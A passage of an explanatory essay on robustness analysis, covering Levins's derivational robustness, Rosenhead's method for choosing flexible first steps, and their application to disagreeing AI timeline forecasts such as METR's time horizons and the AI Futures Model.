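Kuorikoski and colleagues count two auxiliary assumptions as independent if modellers have no prior reason to think that they affect the result in a similar way. Their example is a finding in geographical economics that economic activity concentrates in a few places when transport is cheap, economies of scale are high and market power is strong. In some models, the cost of transport rises in a straight line with distance. In others, a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both versions realistically make cost rise with distance. The straight line and the melting are false, but economists have no reason to expect them to distort the result in the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues thought that rivals who wanted to show that a result is fragile would counteract biased selection. They conceded that robustness analysis can't help a field that never questions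 its core.

Models can share an error that modellers have no reason to suspect, as the group-selection models did. Modellers who follow this definition can therefore reasonably treat their assumptions as independent and still be wrong.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, found a different fault in the original version of the account, published in 2010. That version required that deriving R from the core and one auxiliary assumption should not change how strongly a modeller expects to derive R from the core and another. But the core appears in both derivations, so the first success makes the second more likely. Lehtinen (2024), in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepted this criticism of the account he had co-written. He argued that small gains in confidence don't require this condition, but that high confidence would require modellers to show that every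 false assumption is independent.

Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, used probability theory to work out when varying a model's assumptions helps confirm a hypothesis. They considered two models of financial markets that reproduce patterns standard theory fails to explain, such as the tendency of large price changes to follow one another. One model treats traders like particles in a fluid that is changing phase, and the other treats them like a population under natural selection. Both assume that traders make decisions in different ways, and Casini and Landes argued that agreement between two such different models can confirm that this assumption is necessary to explain the patterns. They also found cases in which the auxiliary assumptions are not independent and repeating one model confirms more than varying it. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for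 confirmatory robustness*, rejects the comparison with repeated experiments, because repeating an experiment produces new data, while deriving the same result again from the same assumptions teaches the modeller nothing.

Even full independence might not be enough to make agreement among models evidence about the world. If several models with different false assumptions all imply R, their shared core can explain the agreement, because it makes R true in every model whether or not the real system behaves that way. Harris considers it misleading to think that it would be a remarkable coincidence for R to be false of the real system. Wimsatt's example of the table is different because the table itself affects both what people see and what they feel, whereas a fish population has no such effect on a set of equations.

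In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier (2022) argues, on the contrary, that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement among experiments, because confirmation theory does not distinguish between sources of evidence. This is most plausible for models with a record of accurate predictions, since scientists can treat those models much like instruments.

### Can anyone learn from a tautology?

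Orzack and Sober returned to the subject with Brian McLoone in *The epistemic status of derivational robustness* (2025). A result has derivational robustness if it follows from several models with the same core and different auxiliary assumptions. According to Lehtinen, McLoone, Orzack and Sober argue that existing accounts of how such robustness confirms depend on treating tautologies as evidence. If C and V₂ together imply R, the statement that they do is a logical truth, which holds whatever the world is like. Standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. For any hypothesis H and logical truth T,

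P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

so learning T can't change the probability of H.

Lehtinen accepts this for a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from every assumption, and who would therefore have no use for robustness analysis. Real modellers have to work out what their assumptions imply, and what they discover can reasonably change their beliefs. McLoone, Orzack and Sober themselves invited proposals that depart from standard probability theory, and Lehtinen offers two rules. When modellers derive R from a new combination of assumptions, they should become more confident that R depends on each assumption in it. When they derive R without an assumption they had used before, they should conclude that R doesn't depend on it.

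For example, Volterra's model assumes that prey can't take cover, but later modellers derived the same pesticide effect from models in which prey can. By Lehtinen's rules, they should stop attributing the effect to the lack of cover and become more confident that the core is responsible. They learn more if they had seriously suspected that cover mattered, and almost nothing if they had already expected it to be irrelevant.

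The rules also increase confidence in every auxiliary assumption that remains, including false ones. They concern whether R needs an assumption, whereas a robust theorem is the claim that the core is enough to produce R, other things equal. Deriving R without one auxiliary assumption shows that R doesn't need that assumption. It doesn't show that R needs the core, which modellers have to test by removing the core. Climate scientists do this in control runs, where models without the rise in carbon dioxide typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C.

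Lehtinen agrees with Orzack and Sober that robustness can't change how strongly direct data support a result, but he thinks it can strengthen indirect support. For example, climate models that include rising carbon dioxide imply both the warming already measured and further warming. The measurements support the core assumptions the models share, and those assumptions support the projection of further warming. Robustness strengthens this indirect support by making it more likely that both results come from the core and not from, say, a false assumption about clouds. Both results have to be robust, because if the projection depended on the cloud assumption and the past warming didn't, the measurements would not support the projection. The indirect support would also weaken if someone later derived the past warming without any rise in carbon dioxide.

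Usually at least one false assumption remains in all the models, so the measurements support only the core and that assumption together. In a separate paper, McLoone objects that a combination containing a known falsehood has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Lehtinen replies that by this standard nobody could confirm any model, and that modellers may have good reason to think the leftover assumption makes no difference. That reason has to come from their knowledge of the subject, because their derivations haven't yet ruled out that the result depends on the assumption. Lehtinen also acknowledges that a robust theorem may remain improbable and that the extra support from robustness "may never be very strong".

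## How does Rosenhead's method choose a first step that keeps good options open?

Rosenhead's method, unlike Levins's, is for people who must commit to something now, will make more decisions later, and don't yet know what conditions they will face.

Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, considered companies that expand through investments spread over many years. The plan that looks best on present knowledge may turn out to be a poor one if conditions change enough, and by then the company can't undo its early investments. Gupta and Rosenhead therefore advised choosing early steps that keep as many good plans open as possible. Their case study was an expansion programme that needed sites for new consumer goods factories.

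In *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Strategic Decisions*, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972) used this advice to criticize optimization, the usual aim of operational research. They argued that maximizing one quantity, such as profit, often does not represent what managers want, and they developed their alternative using another factory location problem.

Rosenhead's method depends on a distinction between decisions and plans. *Scenario-Robustness Methodology* (Rizakou, 1995), a thesis that Rosenhead supervised, explains the distinction. A decision commits resources, and only a further decision can reverse it. A plan is a working hypothesis about future decisions. A company that has bought land for one factory has made a decision, but its intention to build two more is only a plan, which it can drop. An optimizer looks for the best complete plan and then carries out its first step.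 Rosenhead and colleagues instead compared the possible first steps, using plans only to find out where each step could lead.

Individuals can use the method as well as large organizations. In *An Education in Robustness*, Rosenhead (1978) applied it to a 14-year-old girl's choice of examination subjects. He compared combinations of subjects by the desirable careers each would keep open, and balanced this against choosing subjects for their own interest. He kept the technique very simple, partly because the girl had to understand and accept the analysis.

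### Counting what stays open

The planners first choose a planning horizon, the future date at which they will compare outcomes. They list the initial commitments they could make now and the outcomes that might exist at the horizon, such as different sets of factory sites. Then they judge which outcomes would be acceptable and work out which of these each initial commitment leaves within reach. The robustness score of commitment i is

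rᵢ = n(Sᵢ) / n(S)

where n(S) is the number of acceptable outcomes and n(Sᵢ) is the number of those still reachable after commitment i.

Suppose a company must open its first new factory at site A or site B and will add others over the next ten years. The planners find 12 acceptable plans, each a different set of sites. Starting at A keeps three of them within reach, including the best one. Starting at B keeps eight others within reach, and the twelfth requires starting elsewhere. Each site's score is the share of acceptable plans it keeps open, which is 3/12, or 0.25, for A and 8/12, or 0.67, for B. An optimizer would choose A because the best plan starts there. Robustness analysis favours B because a company that starts at A has only two acceptable alternatives if the best plan fails.

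The planners then consider a second possible future, in which transport costs much more and only five sets of sites are acceptable. Starting at A leaves four of these within reach and starting at B leaves one, so A now ranks above B instead of below it.

| Future | Acceptable outcomes | Kept by A | Kept by B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
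| Second | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the planners combine these scores into one total, the site that scores higher depends on how they combine them. If they average the two scores, A leads by 0.53 to 0.43. If they add up the outcomes first, B leads because it keeps 9 of 17 (0.53) and A keeps 7 of 17 (0.41). Averaging gives both futures equal weight, whereas adding up the outcomes gives more weight to the future with more acceptable outcomes. Neither is an obvious way to choose a factory site, which is a good reason to report a separate score for each future.

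Rizakou's related objection was that averages treat all futures as equally likely. Planners could assign different probabilities, but Rizakou thought this would defeat the purpose of robustness analysis, which people turn to when they are too uncertain for probabilities to mean much. Separate scores for each future often don't identify a winner, because one commitment rarely scores best in all of them. Rizakou suspected that when one does, the planners would probably have known it was best before they started.

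### Bad outcomes, unfinished plans and other people

A commitment that keeps many good outcomes open may keep many bad ones open too. Rizakou therefore also calculated debility, a measure that Caplin and Kornbluth introduced in 1975. It is the number of unacceptable outcomes still reachable after a commitment, divided by the total number of unacceptable outcomes, so a low score is better. If the first future has ten unacceptable sets of sites, and six remain possible after starting at B but only one after starting at A, then B has a debility of 0.60 and A has a debility of 0.10.

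It is unclear how much this should count against B. If the company controls every later step and learns in time which future it is in, it can avoid the six bad outcomes. Debility matters more when the company may learn too late, or when someone else's actions could force it into a bad outcome.

Despite the objection to averages, Rizakou proposed a combined score for comparing commitments across large tables:

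α × (average robustness) − (1 − α) × (average debility)

The planners choose α between 0 and 1, and set it higher if they are more willing to take risks. Rizakou applied the formula to planning HIV and AIDS services, where nobody knew how many patients there would be or when new drugs would arrive. It makes the trade-off between good and bad outcomes explicit, but it still averages over futures, and Rizakou acknowledged that this treats them as equally likely.

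Gupta and Rosenhead paired robustness with stability, which usually refers to how well a system would work if the later steps in the plan never happened. For example, a company might run out of money after building its first factory. It would then matter very little how many sets of four factories the company could have gone on to build. A first factory can score high on robustness and still be useless on its own.

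Other people may also react to the first step in ways that close off acceptable outcomes. In April 1982, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) issued a working paper on robustness in industrial planning that subtracts these outcomes from the number left open. If a competitor responded to a factory at B by buying land that two of the eight remaining sets of sites require, B's score in the first future would fall from 0.67 to 0.50.

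### How much depends on the list of outcomes

A robustness score can depend heavily on where planners draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable programmes. In UNIDO's example, a developing country compares nine programmes, each of which would build up five industries. All nine count as acceptable and would raise income per head by the same amount, but their costs range from $780 million to $1,550 million. One industry in the cheapest programme belongs to only two of the nine, so starting with it scores 0.22. UNIDO recommended starting with an industry that belongs to seven programmes and scores 0.78.

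A third industry belongs to five programmes and scores only 0.56, but those five include the three cheapest. If the government can spend at most $900 million, four programmes remain acceptable, and this industry ties with UNIDO's choice at 0.75. With a limit of $830 million, three programmes remain, and this industry scores 1.00 while UNIDO's choice scores 0.67. UNIDO's recommendation depended on treating programmes as equally good even when they cost almost twice as much as the cheapest.

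There are two reasons to accept a threshold anyway. The first is that finding the exact optimum can be expensive. In *Reply to Comment by C. B. Chapman*, Benham imagined a decision-maker who hears this and settles for anything within 5% of the optimum. The second reason, from Rizakou, is more important for public planning, where people often want different things. Optimizing requires putting jobs, costs and health on one scale. With thresholds, people can agree on a minimum standard for each without agreeing on how much money a job is worth. They may still disagree about the minimums, so it makes sense to calculate the scores under several and check whether the options' order changes.

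A threshold also discards information about how good the acceptable outcomes are. *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions* (1973), a comment on the 1972 paper in the same journal, described robustness as a supplementary criterion and restated it in standard decision-theory notation. Each sequence of decisions s has a performance m(s, e) in each future environment e. A robustness score depends only on whether m(s, e) passes the threshold, so a barely acceptable outcome counts as much as an excellent one. In the factory example, the best outcome adds 1/12 to A's score, and the worst acceptable one would add the same amount. Planners can partly correct this by using more categories, such as desirable, acceptable, undesirable and catastrophic, but every outcome within a category still counts the same.

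Planners also have to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose four of the eight sets of sites that B keeps are nearly identical, differing only in which side of a road the last factory is on. Merging these four into one reduces the total from 12 to 9 and the number B keeps from eight to five. B's score drops from 0.67 to 0.56, and A's rises from 0.25 to 0.33, although nothing about either site has changed. If all eight were variations on two sets, A would score higher than B, at 0.50 to 0.33.

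This objection is harder to answer than the one about thresholds, because there may be no natural unit for counting outcomes. Near-identical outcomes are also likely to fail together. If a new law bans factories in that district, B loses all four at once, so they provide much less protection than four outcomes in different places. The count has to reflect the differences that matter under the uncertainty the planners are worried about, and they need to know a good deal about that uncertainty to identify them.

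In *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis*, Wong and Rosenhead (2000) revised the method's foundations, partly in response to empirical research. They identified its basic concepts and how they relate, then used these to write new definitions of the robustness score. Precise definitions can prevent some mistakes, such as counting the same set of factories three times because a company could build them in three different orders. Planners still have to judge whether two sets of factories differ enough to count separately.

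### Probabilities and the price of flexibility

The basic formula contains no probabilities. UNIDO proposed multiplying each future's score by that future's probability and adding the results. In the factory example, B then beats A only if the first future has a probability above about 59%. A company that can't estimate the probability precisely may still be confident that it is well above or below that figure. This partly answers Rizakou, since rough probabilities can sometimes be enough. But the weighted score still has every problem with the counts, and it measures the average share of acceptable outcomes, which isn't the same as expected benefit.

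Flexibility also costs money, as UNIDO acknowledged. The industry it recommended isn't in the cheapest programme, and the cheapest programme that includes it costs $20 million more. Keeping seven programmes open instead of two may be worth the extra money, but we can't tell from the robustness scores whether it is.

Open options are also worth less if the planner won't learn anything before choosing among them. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) therefore proposes a measure of flexibility that explicitly accounts for information that may arrive. If the company will know no more in ten years than it does today, it has little reason to give up the best plan to keep eight others open, unless it expects its aims to change.

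Real options analysis estimates what flexibility is worth in money. A financial option is a right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, without having to. A real option is a similar right over a project, such as the right to postpone, expand or abandon it. If a later investment would cost I and be worth V, the holder will invest only if V exceeds I, so the right pays max(V − I, 0). Suppose a plant costs £100 million and will turn out to be worth either £150 million or £70 million, with equal probability. Committing now gives an expected profit of £10 million. Waiting to find out, and building only in the good case, gives an expected £25 million if we ignore interest and any income lost by waiting. The flexibility is therefore worth £15 million, which a company can compare with the cost of waiting.

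Dyson and Oliveira (2007), in *Flexibility, Robustness and Real Options*, applied three methods to a firm that wants to enter the UK electricity market, and each method favoured a different first step. The firm can buy a gas plant or a coal plant now, or wait, and it can invest again after two years. An ordinary decision tree, which used the firm's own probabilities and a 15% discount rate, favoured waiting, which was worth £76 million, compared with £36 million for buying the coal plant immediately. The real options calculation favoured buying the gas plant immediately, which was worth £914 million, compared with £836 million for waiting. Robustness analysis favoured buying the coal plant.

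Much of the difference between the first two comes from their inputs. The real options calculation used the risk-free interest rate of 5% and replaced the firm's probabilities with ones inferred from the share price of British Energy, an electricity company. Dyson and Oliveira assumed that in two years the share price would rise from 730 pence to 1,095 if electricity prices were high, and fall to 487 if they were not. For the shares to be worth 730 pence today at 5% interest, the probability of high electricity prices had to be 52.3%, whereas the firm believed it was 40%. If they had assumed a rise to 1,200 pence, the same calculation would have given about 45%. The inferred probabilities therefore depend on a guess about how far the shares would move, as well as on the market price.

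The robustness analysis needed only a rating for each outcome under four combinations of gas and electricity prices. Owning two gas plants would be catastrophic if gas was expensive and electricity cheap. Dyson and Oliveira found that starting with coal dominated the alternatives on both robustness and debility, but it ruled out owning two gas plants, which would have been best if gas was cheap and electricity expensive. They concluded that robustness analysis may lead to safer choices but can miss the most profitable strategy. They also warned that a real options calculation can lead to choosing a project that relies too heavily on one desirable outcome.

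Real options analysis is the better tool when a firm can estimate cash flows and find traded assets that behave like its project. A teenager choosing examination subjects probably can't do either. The same is probably true of the poor communities in *Robustness analysis for sustainable community development*, in which Namen, Bornstein and Rosenhead (2009) used robustness analysis with people planning their own food production.

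### What the scores are for

UNIDO wanted governments to maximize robustness. In the same year, *Are Robustness Measures Robust?* (Argüden 1982) criticized attempts to fit a measure of robustness into an optimization. Argüden agreed that decision-makers facing poorly understood policy problems care more about robustness than optimality, but thought that forcing such problems into standard models oversimplified them. The examples above support this criticism. A planner who picks the highest robustness score is optimizing again, and the result can depend on an arbitrary threshold or on whether four similar outcomes count as one.

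Rosenhead didn't intend planners to use the scores that way. Dyson and Oliveira quote his view that the analysis should "initiate a process of reflection and research". In one of their illustrations, the commitment with the highest score keeps five of the six desirable outcomes open in one future but rules out an outcome that might be highly desirable in either. A planner who noticed this might reject the commitment despite its score. In the factory example, the reversal between futures would lead the company to investigate how likely transport costs are to rise, and whether it could buy an option on land near A while building at B.

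This defence answers most of the objections to the formula, since planners can disregard a score based on a bad list of outcomes. It also makes the method harder to evaluate, because if planners may overrule the scores whenever they have a good reason, the success or failure of a decision may have little to do with the method. A fairer test would be whether robustness analysis helps planners notice closed-off options they would otherwise have missed.

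## What can either method add when AI timeline models disagree?

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of capability. All such models contain idealizations, and nobody can yet check their long-range predictions, so Levins's test is natural to try. Rosenhead's method is also relevant because organizations have to hire people and start projects before they know which model is right. The applications below are illustrations, not the forecasters' own work.

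### What the models predict

Many forecasts start from the work of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the system has an even chance of completing. In early 2025 METR put the horizon of leading systems at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The simplest timeline model extends this trend. In early 2026, when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, *METR Time Horizons* gave a median estimate of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), even though it predicted that growth would slow.

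The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, simulates more of the process. Its model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding and research, which makes effective compute grow faster. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) uses the model to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding.

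The group changed its forecast in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would do better with such an AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI.

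METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a rival model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

| Forecast | Milestone | Main inputs and structure | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation, early 2026 | AGI | METR's time horizons, extended with a slowdown | about 2029 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | eight-parameter model of automation | about 2032 |
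| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Automated Coder | simulation with feedback, using time horizons, coding speedup and revenue | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Model, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | the same simulation, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |

Levins's test needs models that address the same question, but these models address different ones. A company could automate its coding and still need people to decide which experiments to run. It could also automate 99% of its research and find that the last 1% limits its overall speed. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2032 therefore comes from different definitions, and some comes from the 2032 estimate being nine months older than METR's findings about Anthropic. But in the August forecast, three authors used the same model and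 milestone, and their medians still differed by as much as 26 months.

### One assumption that sets the date

The earliest version of this disagreement concerned the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, whose modellers gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) argued that the case for this curve was conceptually flawed and that the models lacked enough empirical support.

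Some invented numbers show how much the curve matters. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. If every doubling takes as long, ten doublings take 50 months and twenty take 100. If each takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. The total can never exceed

5 + 5(0.9) + 5(0.9)² + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its length at the start. A forecaster who adopts this curve has largely fixed the date already, and evidence about how capable AI is today can barely change it.

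Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and had by then released an updated model, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The forecasters replied that their model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a successor that put full automation of coding three to five years later. A significant part of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, but the date still depended heavily on the curve. According to METR, changing the parameter that controls the curve could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

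The date is therefore fragile in Levins's sense, at least when modellers derive it from time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the horizons themselves in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by about four months, and a factor of 20 shifts it by about 16 months.

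Even a stable doubling time may not reflect steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that treats the two steps as equal may make an easy stretch look like fast progress.

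### Three routes to the same date

By August 2026 the AI Futures team had itself listed the uncertain growth curve among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. It added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

The team also published a simple version of the speedup method. It assumes that AI makes programmers u times as fast and that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. Growing u − 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A starting speedup of 1.2, the top of the range METR had measured in an experiment, would give about May 2029. A starting speedup of 4, the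 average in a survey of Anthropic staff, would give about September 2027. These last two dates are 20 months apart, compared with 21 years for the growth curve.

All three methods led to similar dates in the full model. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign about the robustness of our forecasts", and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the methods had agreed independently. This reasoning is close to Levins's and is somewhat persuasive. Revenue and programmers' speed are different quantities, so an error in measuring one need not affect the other. Kokotajlo also guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied.

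But the methods were less independent than they looked. One person chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple speedup model before choosing his parameters for that method. More importantly, each method was used only to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The team then fed all three estimates into the same simulation, which used the same assumptions about how computing power grows and how research turns into better AI.

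Three months later, that shared part of the model came into doubt. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, all three methods shared an error that comparing them could not reveal. The biologists' models of group selection had agreed for a similar reason.

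The November forecasts agree too. Apart from the filtered simulation, they include several simpler methods, all predicting the Superhuman AI Researcher:

- extending the recent trend in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running), which gives July or September 2027
- extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, which gives late 2027
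- extending the speedup that staff report, which gives mid-2028.

These three are useful because they leave out an assumption the simulation depends on, that better AI speeds up research. The date still stays within about 18 months of February 2027, so recent trends are enough to get an early date, if they continue.

The trends come largely from one company, however. The automation levels are Anthropic's own figures, the reported speedups come from its staff, and METR's report, the biggest influence on the new forecasts, is about Anthropic. That report is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Shared inputs had moved the forecasts before. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR's measurements were a major reason Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in spring 2026.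 Those measurements may also become less reliable as AI improves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Agreement on a direction

The claim that automating AI research speeds up AI progress survives much better than any date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to find out how much faster researchers must be working. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

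speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

and with experimental compute growing as before, labour must be four to nine times as productive. Because the easiest discoveries come first, keeping up the faster pace requires more still, so Cotra arrived at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, challenged two inputs to this calculation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also found the reported speedups implausible. If AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best AI. In a survey at OpenAI, the median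 researcher would give up only 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT 5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies researchers work 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

The survey probably understates the total effect, because GPT 5.2 was already helping researchers, but Tadepalli's figure is still above 1. Cotra and Tadepalli agree that AI speeds up progress, though they disagree about how much. Their agreement can be written as a robust theorem: other things equal, if AI makes researchers more productive, AI progresses faster than it otherwise would.

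The theorem is safe partly because it is modest. Every model in which labour contributes to progress implies it, so deriving it again adds little. Whether the acceleration feeds on itself is a much more consequential question, and the answer depends on the parameters. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, improvements in research taste alone produce ever-faster progress if

m > β

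where m is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Lifland's parameters met this condition in 38% of simulations.

Agreement about AI research also doesn't extend to superintelligence. The AI Futures team gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, treating this as a further product of AI research. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that AI research cannot supply quickly. Tadepalli adds that METR's report contains no evidence about this step.

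### Choosing a first step under both timelines

Forecasters also disagree about whether anyone should plan around such models. titotal objected most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the criticism of the growth curve but defends using the models. Other readers asked what better model they should use. That is a fair question, because someone who ignores every forecast still has to decide whether to begin a five-year project.

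One approach is to look for plans that don't depend on a single date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Planners can apply this advice by using Rosenhead's score to compare first steps.

The numbers in this example are invented. A charity can afford two of four projects: a team that evaluates AI systems, a policy team that advises governments, a short research project and a long research programme. The long programme takes four years and each of the others takes six months. The charity can work on only one project at a time, starting in January 2027, and must finish both before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. In the early future it arrives at the end of 2027, and in the late future at the end of 2032.

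In the early future, any two of the three shorter projects are acceptable, which gives three acceptable outcomes. In the late future, the charity expects more from its spending. It would accept the long programme with any one of the shorter projects, or the evaluation team with the policy team, which gives four.

| First commitment | Kept if early | Kept if late | Score if early | Score if late |
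|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Long research programme | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wait a year | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

Waiting is less cautious than it may look. It keeps every acceptable outcome open in the late future but none in the early one, because it uses up time the charity can't spare. The long programme has the same problem, and only the evaluation team keeps an acceptable outcome within reach in both futures. Waiting's perfect score in the late future also overstates its value, because the score ignores the work left undone in the meantime. If the charity lost its funding after a year, waiting would have achieved nothing.

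The scores depend on what counts as acceptable, as they did for factory sites. Suppose the charity would accept finishing only one project in the early future, which raises the number of acceptable outcomes there to six. Starting with the evaluation team keeps three of them open, and so does waiting six months. The two options then score the same, even though the charity could finish two projects if it started with the evaluation team and only one if it waited.

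Waiting makes more sense if the charity will soon learn which future it is in. Forecasts do change quickly, as the AI Futures team's did between August and November. But waiting six months would use up half the time available in the early future, and an evaluation team could itself produce evidence about how fast AI is improving.

The charity can also ask how much the disagreement about dates matters to its decision. If it weights the scores by probability, the evaluation team scores higher than waiting whenever the early future has more than a 43% chance. Someone who gives that future 45% and someone who gives it 70% should therefore both choose the team over waiting, while someone who gives it 20% should wait. Lifland similarly said in the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same actions.

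The example assumes that the charity can't influence the arrival date, which is reasonable for a small organization but would be wrong for a government or a leading AI company. The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and Lifland and colleagues argue that companies should pause or slow it. For anyone able to do that, the first step partly determines which future occurs.
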